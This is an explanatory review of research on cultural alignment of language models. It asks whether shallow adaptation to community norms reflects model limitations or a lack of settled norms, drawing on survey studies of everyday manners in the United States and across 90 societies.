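# Why language models adapt only shallowly to a community's norms: a limitation of today's models, or a lack of settled norms to adapt to

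## Shallow adaptation and its two explanations

A large language model is a program that has learned to write by predicting large amounts of text. People in many countries ask these models for advice, and they often want it to fit a particular community. They might ask what a guest owes a host in northern Nigeria, or what counts as rude on a certain online forum. Researchers call the effort to make models fit their advice to a community cultural alignment. A common complaint is that the models change surface details, such as names and foods, but leave the judgement the same. One explanation is that the models may not be good enough yet. Another is that many communities may have no settled norm for a model to match, in which case better models would not fix the problem.

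Shallow adaptation is easy to see in stories written by language models. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had seven models write 199 short stories about everyday life with type 2 diabetes in five African communities: Hausa in northern Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. Each story started from a detailed profile of its main character, with up to 28 particulars such as province, religion and occupation, and an image model illustrated the stories. Nineteen members of the five communities then read the stories, marked the words and parts of pictures that felt right or wrong, and discussed them in focus groups.

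One story had a single Kikuyu name but took its other details from other cultures, so the name felt "thrown in". Readers from three communities, none of them Zimbabwean, found sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories that were supposed to be about their own people. An AmaXhosa reader found umxhentso, a traditional dance, described as food. Other stories had no mistakes but also no local content, and an AmaXhosa reader said of one that anybody from any culture could have told it.

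Readers marked 9,386 stretches of text and judged 86% of them connected to their community. Yet the Xichangana readers gave their stories an average of only 24.5 points out of 100. A story can get individual details right and still misrepresent the place, or it can fail because it has too few such details.

The models that wrote these stories, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, are well behind current ones, so the stories are poor evidence of what the best models would write now. Five newer models, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories, and their scores correlated closely with the Luo readers' scores (0.82 to 0.89). But they scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than the Xichangana readers did, so they largely missed what those readers disliked.

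### Shallow adaptation and social norms

Shallow adaptation means changing names, foods, phrases or tone for a community while the judgement in the answer, meaning what it recommends or condemns, stays the same or is a stereotype. For example, a user in Kano might ask whether a guest may turn down a second helping, and the model might give the advice it would give in Ohio, with tuwo in place of pasta. That is shallow if Kano and Ohio differ about second helpings, but if they agree, the same advice is right in both places. Calling an adaptation shallow therefore requires some idea of what the right answer would have been.

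Resnicow and colleagues (1999), in *Cultural sensitivity in public health*, made a similar distinction between the surface structure and the deep structure of a health programme. According to a later review of guidance, *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, surface changes fit the language, messages and product brands to the audience, and deep changes fit the programme to the audience's values, beliefs and norms. The reviewers found no guidance that described how to tell the two apart in practice. The same difficulty applies to work on models, where a form of address may be decoration or may reflect a judgement about who outranks whom.

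For social norms the most useful account is that of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*. Take a rule R, a population P and a type of situation S. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P know that R exists and applies in S, and prefer to follow it there on condition that they hold two beliefs:

- that enough other people follow R in S (empirical expectations);
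- that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they do not (normative expectations, with the threat of punishment mattering to some people and not to others).

The preference to conform is conditional. Someone cutting a cake may want the biggest slice but still cut equal ones because she believes that others do so and think she should. If she lost either belief, she would no longer want to conform. By contrast, people brush their teeth whatever they believe about others. Bicchieri reserves the term "norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict, and she counts rules of etiquette as conventions. Research on language models freely mixes norms and conventions, and the expectations are the part of the definition that matters for that research.

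Norms are therefore hard to observe, for two reasons. First, a norm can exist even if nobody is seen to obey it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described. They mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. The norm of repaying favours explains this behaviour, but an observer would have seen no favours repaid. Second, a norm can survive even if most people dislike it. Many women may dislike wearing a veil, yet all of them wear it because each believes that the others do so out of conviction and expect it of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what a person thinks people ought to do from what she believes others think they ought to do, and notes that often only the latter affects behaviour. Researchers often score language models against the World Values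 Survey, a long-running survey of many countries, but its questions are mostly about what respondents themselves think.

A norm is determinate in a given case when there is a fact about what the community requires in that case. Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can be determinate for ordinary cases and indeterminate for odd ones, because norms apply to classes of situations and the edges of a class can be unclear. For example, a norm of returning gifts may not cover a gift that was a bribe, and people may not have settled which gifts are bribes. The definition also refers to "enough members" without fixing a number. A norm can be determinate even if outsiders struggle to learn what it requires.

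A norm is stable when it stays the same long enough for a model to learn it and then be used. Some norms last for generations, including ones that do great harm, while others disappear quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that smoking in public without asking permission became unacceptable rather suddenly, and that new norms have formed quickly among complete strangers.

### Four things a model could aim at

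The target is whatever a model's answers are supposed to match when developers align it to a community. There are at least four candidates, and they can differ widely. In a hypothetical community of 100 adults, a nephew asks his uncle, who is in debt, for school fees. In private, 60 of the adults think the uncle may refuse and 40 think he must pay. But 90 believe that people in his position do pay and that the others expect it, so they would pay in his place. The council of elders has ruled that an uncle in debt owes half the fees.

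If the target is one verdict per case, the answer is that he must pay, because the norm requires it. This target is the most demanding for a community, which must have a norm that settles that particular case. A person in the uncle's position usually wants such a verdict.

The community's average opinion leans the other way, towards refusing. An average requires only a list of members and a question whose answers can be put on a scale, so even passengers who happen to share a train carriage have an average opinion about school fees. The whole spread of opinion, 60 against 40, doesn't require agreement either, but opinions must stay stable long enough to be counted.

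The remaining target is the ruling of the community's own institution, which is only partly available because it requires an institution that members accept and a ruling that covers the case. The institution can be a court, a forum's moderators, or any other body that tells a group which acts are punishable. Members don't have to agree with the ruling.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can serve people who differ. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. A steerably pluralistic model gives an answer that faithfully reflects a specified attribute, such as a culture or a school of ethics.

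Matching the spread of opinion is distributional pluralism. An Overton answer is similar but leaves out how common each opinion is. Answering for a named community is steerable pluralism, which is also where the overview *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts cultural alignment. Sorensen and colleagues observe that if the attribute is an ethical theory, there may be only one faithful answer, whereas the members of a population may disagree. "Answer as the Luo would" therefore does not fully specify a target, because someone still has to choose between a verdict, an average, a spread and a ruling.

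### The two arguments

The limitation view holds that better models, data or training would remove the failures. It assumes that communities have norms in most of the cases people ask about, and that ordinary members know them. For example, the AmaXhosa reader did not hesitate over whether umxhentso is a food, and a Xichangana reader was just as definite that wearing a hat to a medical appointment is disrespectful. The view also assumes that evidence of these norms can reach a model, through text or members' judgements, and that today's models have either seen too little of this evidence or been trained in a way that kept them from using it.

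A fair amount of evidence supports the limitation view. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and finds that coverage in the training data was one of the strongest predictors of performance across languages. It also describes several methods that improved cultural behaviour, such as training on the preferences of native speakers. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) argues in its subtitle that you can't align what isn't in the data. Bicchieri's account suggests one reason why some norms might be missing from the data. Prohibitions such as not staring at passers-by leave little trace, because people mostly obey them and nobody writes them down. Foreigners still learn them by trial and error, which is a point in favour of the limitation view. Sorensen and colleagues also present evidence that the usual methods for turning a model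 into an assistant may narrow the range of opinions in its answers.

The inference from "improves" to "removes" is weak. Bagheri Nezhad says that more data is necessary but insufficient, and adds that cultures are internally diverse. Native speakers' ratings do not obviously solve that problem.

According to the obstacle view, a model can adapt to a community's norms only if those norms are settled, and in many cases they are not. Members disagree about what is expected, their norm does not cover the case, or it changes while the model is still in use. Data and training can only reveal what a community already requires, so on this view the failures will persist in those cases. This would also explain why models adapt only shallowly. Whether sadza is Zimbabwean and which names are Kikuyu are settled questions, and if such surface facts are the only settled part of a culture, they are all a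 model can get right.

Several critics of current practice hold a similar view. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) treats culture as a process that people enact, and argues that models that learn cultural facts from what people say about cultures will learn stereotypes. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 tests of cultural ability and finds that they repeatedly treat countries as cultures and overlook the variety inside them. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) compares culture to a fractal, equally intricate at every scale, and concludes that more data will not be enough.

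None of this quite amounts to the strongest form of the obstacle view. Orlowski and colleagues think that alignment becomes feasible once developers narrow the context far enough, which implies that narrow contexts do have norms to align to. And a community too large and varied to have one norm may contain smaller communities that each have one. The main question is how often the second premise is true, that is, how many of the cases people really ask about have no determinate and stable norm. It also matters whether the model is meant to match a community's verdict or its spread of opinion. A divided community may have no verdict, but it still has a spread of opinion, so the division doesn't explain why a model gets that spread wrong.

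### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions about a model that aims at one verdict per case.

| What to look at | Limitation view | Obstacle view |
|---|---|---|
| Better models, data or training | Error keeps falling, down to the rate at which members themselves slip | Error falls for a while and then levels off |
| Cases where members agree on what is required | Error remains only as long as models are weak | Little or no error |
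| A norm that an experimenter has fixed by design | Error can remain | Error disappears |
| Cases where members disagree | Error may be higher at first, but better models reduce it | Error stays high for any model |

The row about a norm fixed by design is the clearest test. When an experimenter writes the rule, a lack of settled norms can't explain an error, which must come from the model or the measurement.

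Agreement among people comes close to this without an experimenter. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned items from personality questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They asked ten people per dilemma which action was better, and put the same dilemmas to 25 models. Where at least eight of the ten agreed, some of the strongest models still recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20% of cases, and small models often did no better than chance. This seems to support the view that shallow adaptation is a limitation of today's models, since errors remained even where people agreed and larger models made fewer of them. But ten people is a small sample. If the public were evenly split, eight or more of ten would still agree about one time in nine. The researchers also did not ask the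 models to answer for any named community, so the result bears on cultural adaptation only by analogy.

Some of the apparent support for the obstacle view in the row about disagreement is arithmetic. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the largest gap between models and people where people were most divided. Suppose a share p of people choose an action and a model always gives the majority's answer. The gap between the model's share and the people's is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is zero when everyone agrees and one half when people split evenly. Any model that always gives the same answer to a dilemma will show this pattern, regardless of what it has learned. The models in the study came close to this, repeating the same choice more than 90% of the time even on dilemmas that split people evenly.

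Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found the same pattern in 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. They then gave the models profiles of the values people tend to invoke on each topic, and reported a 64.3% improvement in alignment. So at least part of the error that came with disagreement was removable, because the models had failed to match a spread of opinion that did exist. To support the obstacle view, a study would have to measure error against a verdict and show that this error rises with disagreement and persists in better models.

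Both views can be true. A model may not know a norm that every member of a community knows, and it may also be asked about a case on which the community has no norm. A model's failure therefore does not by itself show that a norm is missing. Low measured agreement among members does not necessarily show it either. The Xichangana readers agreed poorly by the usual statistic (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.81 for the Hausa readers), but their scores were bunched near the bottom, so they agreed that the stories were bad and differed over which were worse.

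A model's success can mislead too. If half of a community rates an act 1 out of 9 and half rates it 9, the average is 5, the same as if everyone rates it 5. A model that predicts 5 is right in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show whether there is a norm. This applies to any score against national averages, including those from a survey of everyday manners in 90 societies. Finding out whether members share one set of answers requires their individual replies, which anthropologists use in a method called cultural consensus theory.

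A third possible explanation is that flawed measurement makes the models look less adaptable, and the norms less settled, than they are. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They changed only the layout, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries themselves. A study that used one layout could therefore report a cultural leaning that would disappear under another. In a separate test, GPT-4o appeared to value lives differently by nationality when it had to pick a side, but it chose a neutral option in every comparison once the researchers added one. Some of this is a limitation of the models, since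 a model whose opinions depend on the order of the options is hardly representing anyone. When the researchers told the models which country to answer for and used a standard prompt, the replies were about six times as far from real people's answers as people in different countries were from one another. With an optimised prompt, they were about twice as far. Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such tests are worthless, and they allow that stable results may exist in narrow settings. But a single survey score, good or bad, is weak evidence for either view until someone has changed the format and got the same result.

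## Everyday manners in one country and in ninety

Everyday manners are a convenient test of what a language model knows about a community, because researchers can ask people anywhere the same simple questions, such as how appropriate it is to laugh in a library or eat on a bus. The model then tries to predict the average answer in each country, which exists even where people disagree. A group of researchers based mainly in Stockholm has run this test twice, first for the United States and then for 90 societies. The models did very well in the first test but were poor at telling societies apart in the second.

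### Predicting American manners

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings by 555 Americans of 555 scenarios. Each scenario paired one of 37 behaviours, such as flirting, whistling or playing cards, with one of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus or a restroom. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario got about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model, to estimate the average American rating for each scenario five times, and took the mean of its answers.

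GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings. They missed the average by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, and none of the 555 participants came that close with their own ratings. The participants could give only whole numbers, which put them at a disadvantage, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates. The rounded estimates were still closer to the average than the ratings of 553 participants. Three later models did nearly as well.

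| Model | Average error (points) | Participants beaten, exact estimates | Participants beaten, rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%) but had larger errors, so it was better at ranking the scenarios but worse at placing them on the scale. Performance on these two tasks differs much more in the study of 90 societies.

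The models often made the same mistakes, and the errors of every pair correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. All four rated mumbling at the cinema far too low, although it is about the most considerate way to talk there. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, compared with 6.43 from Americans, who may have been thinking of hymns and scripture.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants gave their own ratings while the models estimated the mean. Suppose ten people rate whistling on a bus, and five choose 3 while five choose 7. A model that answers 5 is exactly right, and every person is off by 2, even if all ten know how opinion divides. Scoring answers by their closeness to the mean therefore favours the models, which were trying to estimate it. Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, describes the test as rigged in favour of humans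 because human answers define the right ones, but the mean need not match any person's answer.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate how appropriate a behavior is are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be, and only partly their own preference. That is plausible for many scenarios, since a person can enjoy belching and still rate it as inappropriate. But the ratings don't separate what people themselves think is appropriate from what they believe others expect, and Bicchieri's definition of a social norm depends on that difference.

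A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), removed the mismatch. It had 320 people estimate American norms for 555 scenarios and compared them with six models. The models clearly outperformed the average person, which is a more modest claim than beating nearly everyone but comes from a fairer comparison. People often gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour had to be simply right or wrong, even though their task was to estimate an average. Their errors differed from person to person, so pooling many people's estimates cancelled much of the error. Pooling models helped little because they made similar errors, and combining people's estimates with models' gave the best results.

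Haggstrom points out that the American study tests only whether models know a norm, and that models, like people, can know a norm and ignore it. A milder form of this gap matters for shallow adaptation. A model might estimate correctly that people in some country frown on eating at work, but not mention this when a user there asks for advice about lunch.

Even so, the American results support one assumption of the limitation view, that text can give a model evidence of unwritten rules. They can't show whether this holds for communities that produce less text, or whether a model can tell one community's rules from another's.

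### From one society to ninety

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) describes the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which people in 90 societies answered similar questions between July 2023 and May 2024. The survey combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. The 25,422 participants rated a selection of them on a six-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2.5 to 2.5. In a typical society, about 54 people rated each scenario. Most of the participants whose status is known were students, and local collaborators recruited through channels such as email, social media and survey firms, so the samples don't represent whole populations. To satisfy local ethics committees, collaborators omitted kissing from the survey in Saudi Arabia and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait.

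The survey found a great deal of agreement. Norms varied far more between situations than between societies, and had changed little in twenty years. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the researchers' account for general readers, mentions that behaviour people found inappropriate in rural Bangladesh was typically considered inappropriate in urban Australia too.

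The differences between societies are small but follow a pattern. Some societies give more weight to care, fairness and liberty, and others to loyalty, authority and purity. Societies of the first kind tend to have more permissive norms overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter norms about inconsiderate behaviour. A society's position on this one scale of values accounted for 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness across 71 societies. A model with some information about values in different countries should therefore be able to predict some of the differences in manners.

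Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested how well models do this with country prompting, which means telling a model in its instructions which country to answer for. For each society and scenario, they asked a model five times to estimate the average rating that people from there would give. They first tested GPT-5, which underestimated the differences between societies and ranked societies more accurately on vulgar behaviour. They registered both patterns as predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

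Within a single society, the models put the 150 scenarios in roughly the right order, and their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87. This parallels the American result, and it is little evidence that the models know individual cultures. People nearly everywhere think that arguing at a funeral is worse than talking at a party, so a model that gave the world average for every society would also score well.

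In the American study, GPT-5 came closer to the average than 99% of individual participants, but across the 90 societies it beat only 55% of respondents on average, and in one society only 5%. The three later models beat an average of 46% (GPT-5.4), 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 58% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The task mismatch also applies here and favours the models.

### Getting the order right and getting the size right

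To test knowledge of cultural differences, researchers have to hold the scenario fixed and compare societies. A model can then get the order of the societies wrong or misjudge how far apart they are. Suppose five societies rate singing on a bus at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and a model estimates 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The order is right and the correlation is a perfect 1, but the estimates span only 0.4 points, one fifth of the real range of 2. Estimates of 0.5, 2, 1, 0 and 1.5 would span the full range, but their correlation with the survey would be zero.

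The first fault is compression, which means that a model's estimates differ less between communities than the communities themselves do. Eriksson and colleagues measured it by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. This ratio is 0.2 in the example. For the real models, its average over the 150 scenarios was between 0.43 and 0.49, so their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did.

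Compression alone would be easy to repair. In the example, multiplying each estimate's distance from the middle by five would recover the survey exactly. But the real models also got the order of the societies wrong. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey averages across societies at only 0.23 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 0.33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Depending on the model, 49% to 66% of scenarios had a correlation below 0.30.

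The two faults are connected, because a forecaster who knows little about how societies differ should keep the estimates close together. Let r be the correlation between the estimated and real values for a scenario, and k the ratio of the estimated spread to the real one. If the estimates are right on average, their mean squared error, as a share of the variance between societies, is 1 + k² − 2rk, which is smallest when k equals r. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.27, so the best spread would be about a quarter of the real one, but its estimates had about half. That gives an error of 0.98, compared with 1 for giving every society the world average. Stretching the estimates to the full spread would raise the error to 1.46. This calculation is rough, since it puts averages over 150 scenarios into a formula for one, and it hides the scenarios on which GPT-5 did well. But it indicates that the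 models' main problem is ordering the societies, and that compression is partly what one should expect from a forecaster who knows little about their differences.

Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether the models lack information about the societies or whether the prompts failed to bring it out. They do rule out a general tendency to compress ratings, because within a society the models spread their ratings of different scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did.

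The question's format doesn't explain the result either, although it did affect the answers of the models that Khan and colleagues tested. Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios with two other prompts, one that asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society and one that used a scale from 0 to 100. Across the four models and three prompts, the spread of the estimates was between 39% and 55% of the survey's, and the correlations stayed between 0.21 and 0.33.

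### Noise in the survey

Each survey average is an estimate based on a few dozen people, so even a perfect model would not match the averages perfectly. To check whether this was the main reason for the low correlations, Eriksson and colleagues split the respondents in each society in half. If the averages were mostly noise, the two halves would rank the societies differently.

The Spearman-Brown formula converts the correlation between the halves, h, into the reliability of the full sample, 2h/(1 + h). If the halves correlate at 0.68, for example, the full sample has a reliability of 0.81, so 81% of the variance between societies is real and 19% is noise. The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation that a perfect model could be expected to reach, here 0.90, which was also the average ceiling in the survey. Because the models' own answers vary from one call to the next,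 the researchers calculated a reliability for them as well, and divided each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

| Model | Correlation, observed | Correlation, corrected | Spread compared with survey, observed | Spread compared with survey, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
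| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The corrected correlations range from only 0.26 to 0.40. Survey noise could explain all of Gemini's result only if the ceiling were 0.33 instead of 0.90. The reliability would then be about 0.11 (0.33 squared), so noise would make up nearly nine tenths of the variance between societies, compared with the measured share of about one fifth.

Splitting the sample detects only errors that differ between the halves. If a society's questionnaire had a misleading translation, or its sample came from one unusual university, both halves would share the error and still agree. The survey could be reliable in this sense and still be wrong about the society.

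### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The models were much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models had nearly the same ranking of easy and hard behaviours.

The survey asked people what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem, with options including that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacked sense. The models ranked societies more accurately on behaviours for which a larger share of people chose "vulgar". As the researchers had predicted, this held for all three later models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.54 after they allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario. The share who chose "inconsiderate" had almost no link to how well the models ranked societies.

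Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. Travel guides warn couples about kissing in public in some countries, but few people write about reading a newspaper in a park. This explanation fits the limitation view, because the models succeed on the behaviours that people have probably written about. The researchers call the explanation provisional, since the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

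Someone who holds the obstacle view could explain the same pattern differently. People have firm expectations about kissing in public and may sanction those who ignore them. Perhaps they have no such expectations about newspapers, and a small difference in average ratings reflects mild attitudes rather than a norm. The ratings can't show whether this is true, because they were the survey's only measure of norms. But the models had to predict the ratings, and mild attitudes still have an average, so the absence of a norm would not by itself explain why the models ranked the societies so badly.

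### Development and language

The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. Because the models tended to rate everything too strictly, Eriksson and colleagues removed each society's overall gap between the model and the survey. They compared the remaining error with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. Across 85 societies, the correlation was between −0.52 and −0.77. Adjusting for noisier samples in some societies hardly changed it. UMass Amherst (2026) reported that the older GPT-4o also estimated people's moral concerns more accurately in Western nations.

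Two features of the survey answers account for most of the link with development, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models know rich countries better. More developed societies tended to have a pattern of ratings closer to the world average and larger differences between the ratings of different scenarios. Once the researchers included both features in a regression, the standardised coefficient for development lay between −0.17 and 0.15. It was in the expected direction and clearly different from zero only for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

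The spread of ratings had the largest effect, probably because the models exaggerate the differences between scenarios and so better match societies whose own ratings are far apart. Careless answers may also contribute, since they pull all of a society's averages towards the middle, and the share of participants who passed the survey's attention check varied widely between societies. But development and the spread of ratings are closely correlated (0.71), so the regression can't cleanly separate them, and the models may still know developed societies somewhat better.

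Another result is evidence against the idea that the models know the West best. Eriksson and colleagues looked at how far each society differs from the world average on each scenario. For every point of difference in the survey, the models' estimates moved by 0.18 to 0.29 points in Western societies and by 0.26 to 0.44 in Asian ones. Western societies were easier to estimate mainly because they were closer to what the models would have guessed anyway.

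The models did have a Western default, however, based on their own picture of America. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the United States came second to Australia. These default ratings were not especially close to those of real Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies.

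English prompts might have made the models look worse than they are, so the researchers repeated the test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios in a language used in the local survey, such as Kinyarwanda for Rwanda. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models recovered 22% to 69% of the missing spread. Claude Opus 4.6's spread rose from 41% to 82% of the survey's, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

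The researchers also tested whether the extra differences matched those found in surveys, by asking the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, each in all four countries' languages. Using a country's own language brought the extra differences closer to the surveyed ones in two of the four models, but none of the changes was clearly distinguishable from zero. Switching languages may partly just change how a model uses the rating scale.

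Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a cleaner comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain differences between their answers. The researchers measured how far each model's estimated difference between the countries followed the surveyed one from scenario to scenario, where 1 would mean full recovery and 0 none. The results were −0.02 to 0.10 in English and −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so no model recovered the difference in either language. This is only one pair of societies, and a difference between two averages includes the noise in both, which pulls such figures towards zero. Still, one would expect these results if the models had learned a general picture of Arab countries but little about how they differ.

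### What an average can hide

Defenders of the obstacle view can reply that a society may be divided even when its average is measured reliably. If a society is split evenly between −2.5 and 2.5, two random halves of a large sample will both average close to 0, though the society may have no settled norm. The correction for noise therefore can't show that the 90 societies have settled norms.

The published results of the Global Study contain little about how much people within a society agree. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* cites earlier research that found general agreement, but gives no figure for disagreement in its own samples. Some of the earlier evidence comes from an American study of college students, which Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) describe in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*. In that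 study, conducted about 50 years before theirs, ratings varied mainly by behaviour and situation and much less by rater.

The American ratings behind the first test nevertheless show considerable disagreement. Strimling and colleagues report a median standard error of 0.32 for their averages. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings, so with about 40 ratings the standard deviation is about 2 points on the scale from 0 to 9. The smallest standard error, 0.04, implies near unanimity. The largest for any scenario, 0.53, implies a standard deviation of about 3.4. An even spread over all ten answers would give only 2.9, so many people rating that scenario must have chosen opposite ends of the scale. Some of the disagreement may come from different interpretations of the question, since one person asked about reading in church may picture a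 hymn book and another a novel.

The models predicted the American averages well despite these divisions. This counts against the obstacle view as an explanation of their failure in the 90 societies, because disagreement among members does not in general prevent a model from predicting an average. But the average may not be useful. If a society is divided over whether to kiss a friend at a party, a rating of 0 gives a visitor little help in deciding what to do.

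Division within a society could still distort the test by making the result depend on who answers the survey. Suppose 60% of a society rate a behaviour 2.5 and 40% rate it −2.5. The true average is 0.5, but a sample with the proportions reversed gives −0.5, a point lower. In a society where everyone agrees, it hardly matters whom the researchers recruit. Convenience samples are therefore riskier where people are divided, and splitting such a sample in half won't reveal the error.

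Eriksson and colleagues offer two reasons for trusting their samples. The first is that in 54 societies with many student respondents, the averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with those for the full sample, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. Students make up most of the full samples, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The better evidence is that the survey's measures of belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. These measures cover values rather than manners, but samples that are roughly accurate on values are unlikely to be badly wrong about manners everywhere.

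These four models most likely had a real limitation. They missed differences that the survey measured fairly reliably, and the target they were judged against exists whether or not people agree. It is less certain that newer models share this limitation. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5, but GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not, so comparing them gives poor evidence about progress. The researchers did not turn on extended reasoning for any model, and they did not test Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6, all of which they used in preparing the paper.

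## Larger models, more languages and what the training data contain

Language models have improved quickly at most tasks, and their knowledge of communities may improve too. Shallow adaptation would then be a temporary problem that ordinary progress fixes. The test in 90 societies is weak evidence either way, because it covered only four models from three companies. A better test compares different sizes or successive versions of one family of models, to see whether the more capable ones give answers closer to those of the people they answer for.

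### Language skill and survey answers

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, ran such a test in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They compared three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and three successive OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All six are well behind current models.

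The researchers tested how well each model reproduced a population's spread of opinion. For 35 topics from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, such as abortion and cheating on taxes, they calculated the share of people in favour. They then asked each model to imagine interviews with ten representative citizens about a topic and to summarise the replies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each reply as for or against. The prompt named no country, so only its language indicated who the citizens were. A model's alignment score is the rank correlation between the shares in favour among its imagined citizens and those in the real population. The score is high if the model ranks the topics from least to most popular in roughly the same order as the population does.

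To find out whether language skill improves alignment, the researchers fitted a regression of this form:

alignment = a(model) + c × consistency + b(family, language) × capability

The term a gives each model its own baseline. Consistency is how strongly a model's answers to different wordings of the same topics correlate, and capability is the model's average score on three or four standard tests in the language. The slope b is the quantity of interest, and each model family has one for each language.

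For Gemma, the slope was positive and statistically significant in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, it was clearly positive only in English (0.11). It was indistinguishable from zero in Portuguese (0.09) and Danish (0.01), and negative in Dutch (−0.19).

Each slope is based on only three models, so one unusual model can change it. In Portuguese, for example, GPT-4 Turbo scored much higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o scored about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill may help up to a threshold, after which other factors matter more. That would fit the difference between the families, because the smallest Gemma started with much weaker language skills, scoring 11.5% on a test of Danish idioms, compared with 82% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

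The best alignment scores were only about 0.4. Opinions in most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model that answered in Danish with some other country's survey results would probably have scored higher than all six models. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers used a different kind of correlation for countries.) Giving American opinions in place of Danish ones therefore can't have been the models' main fault. Still, five of the six were closer to American than to local values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

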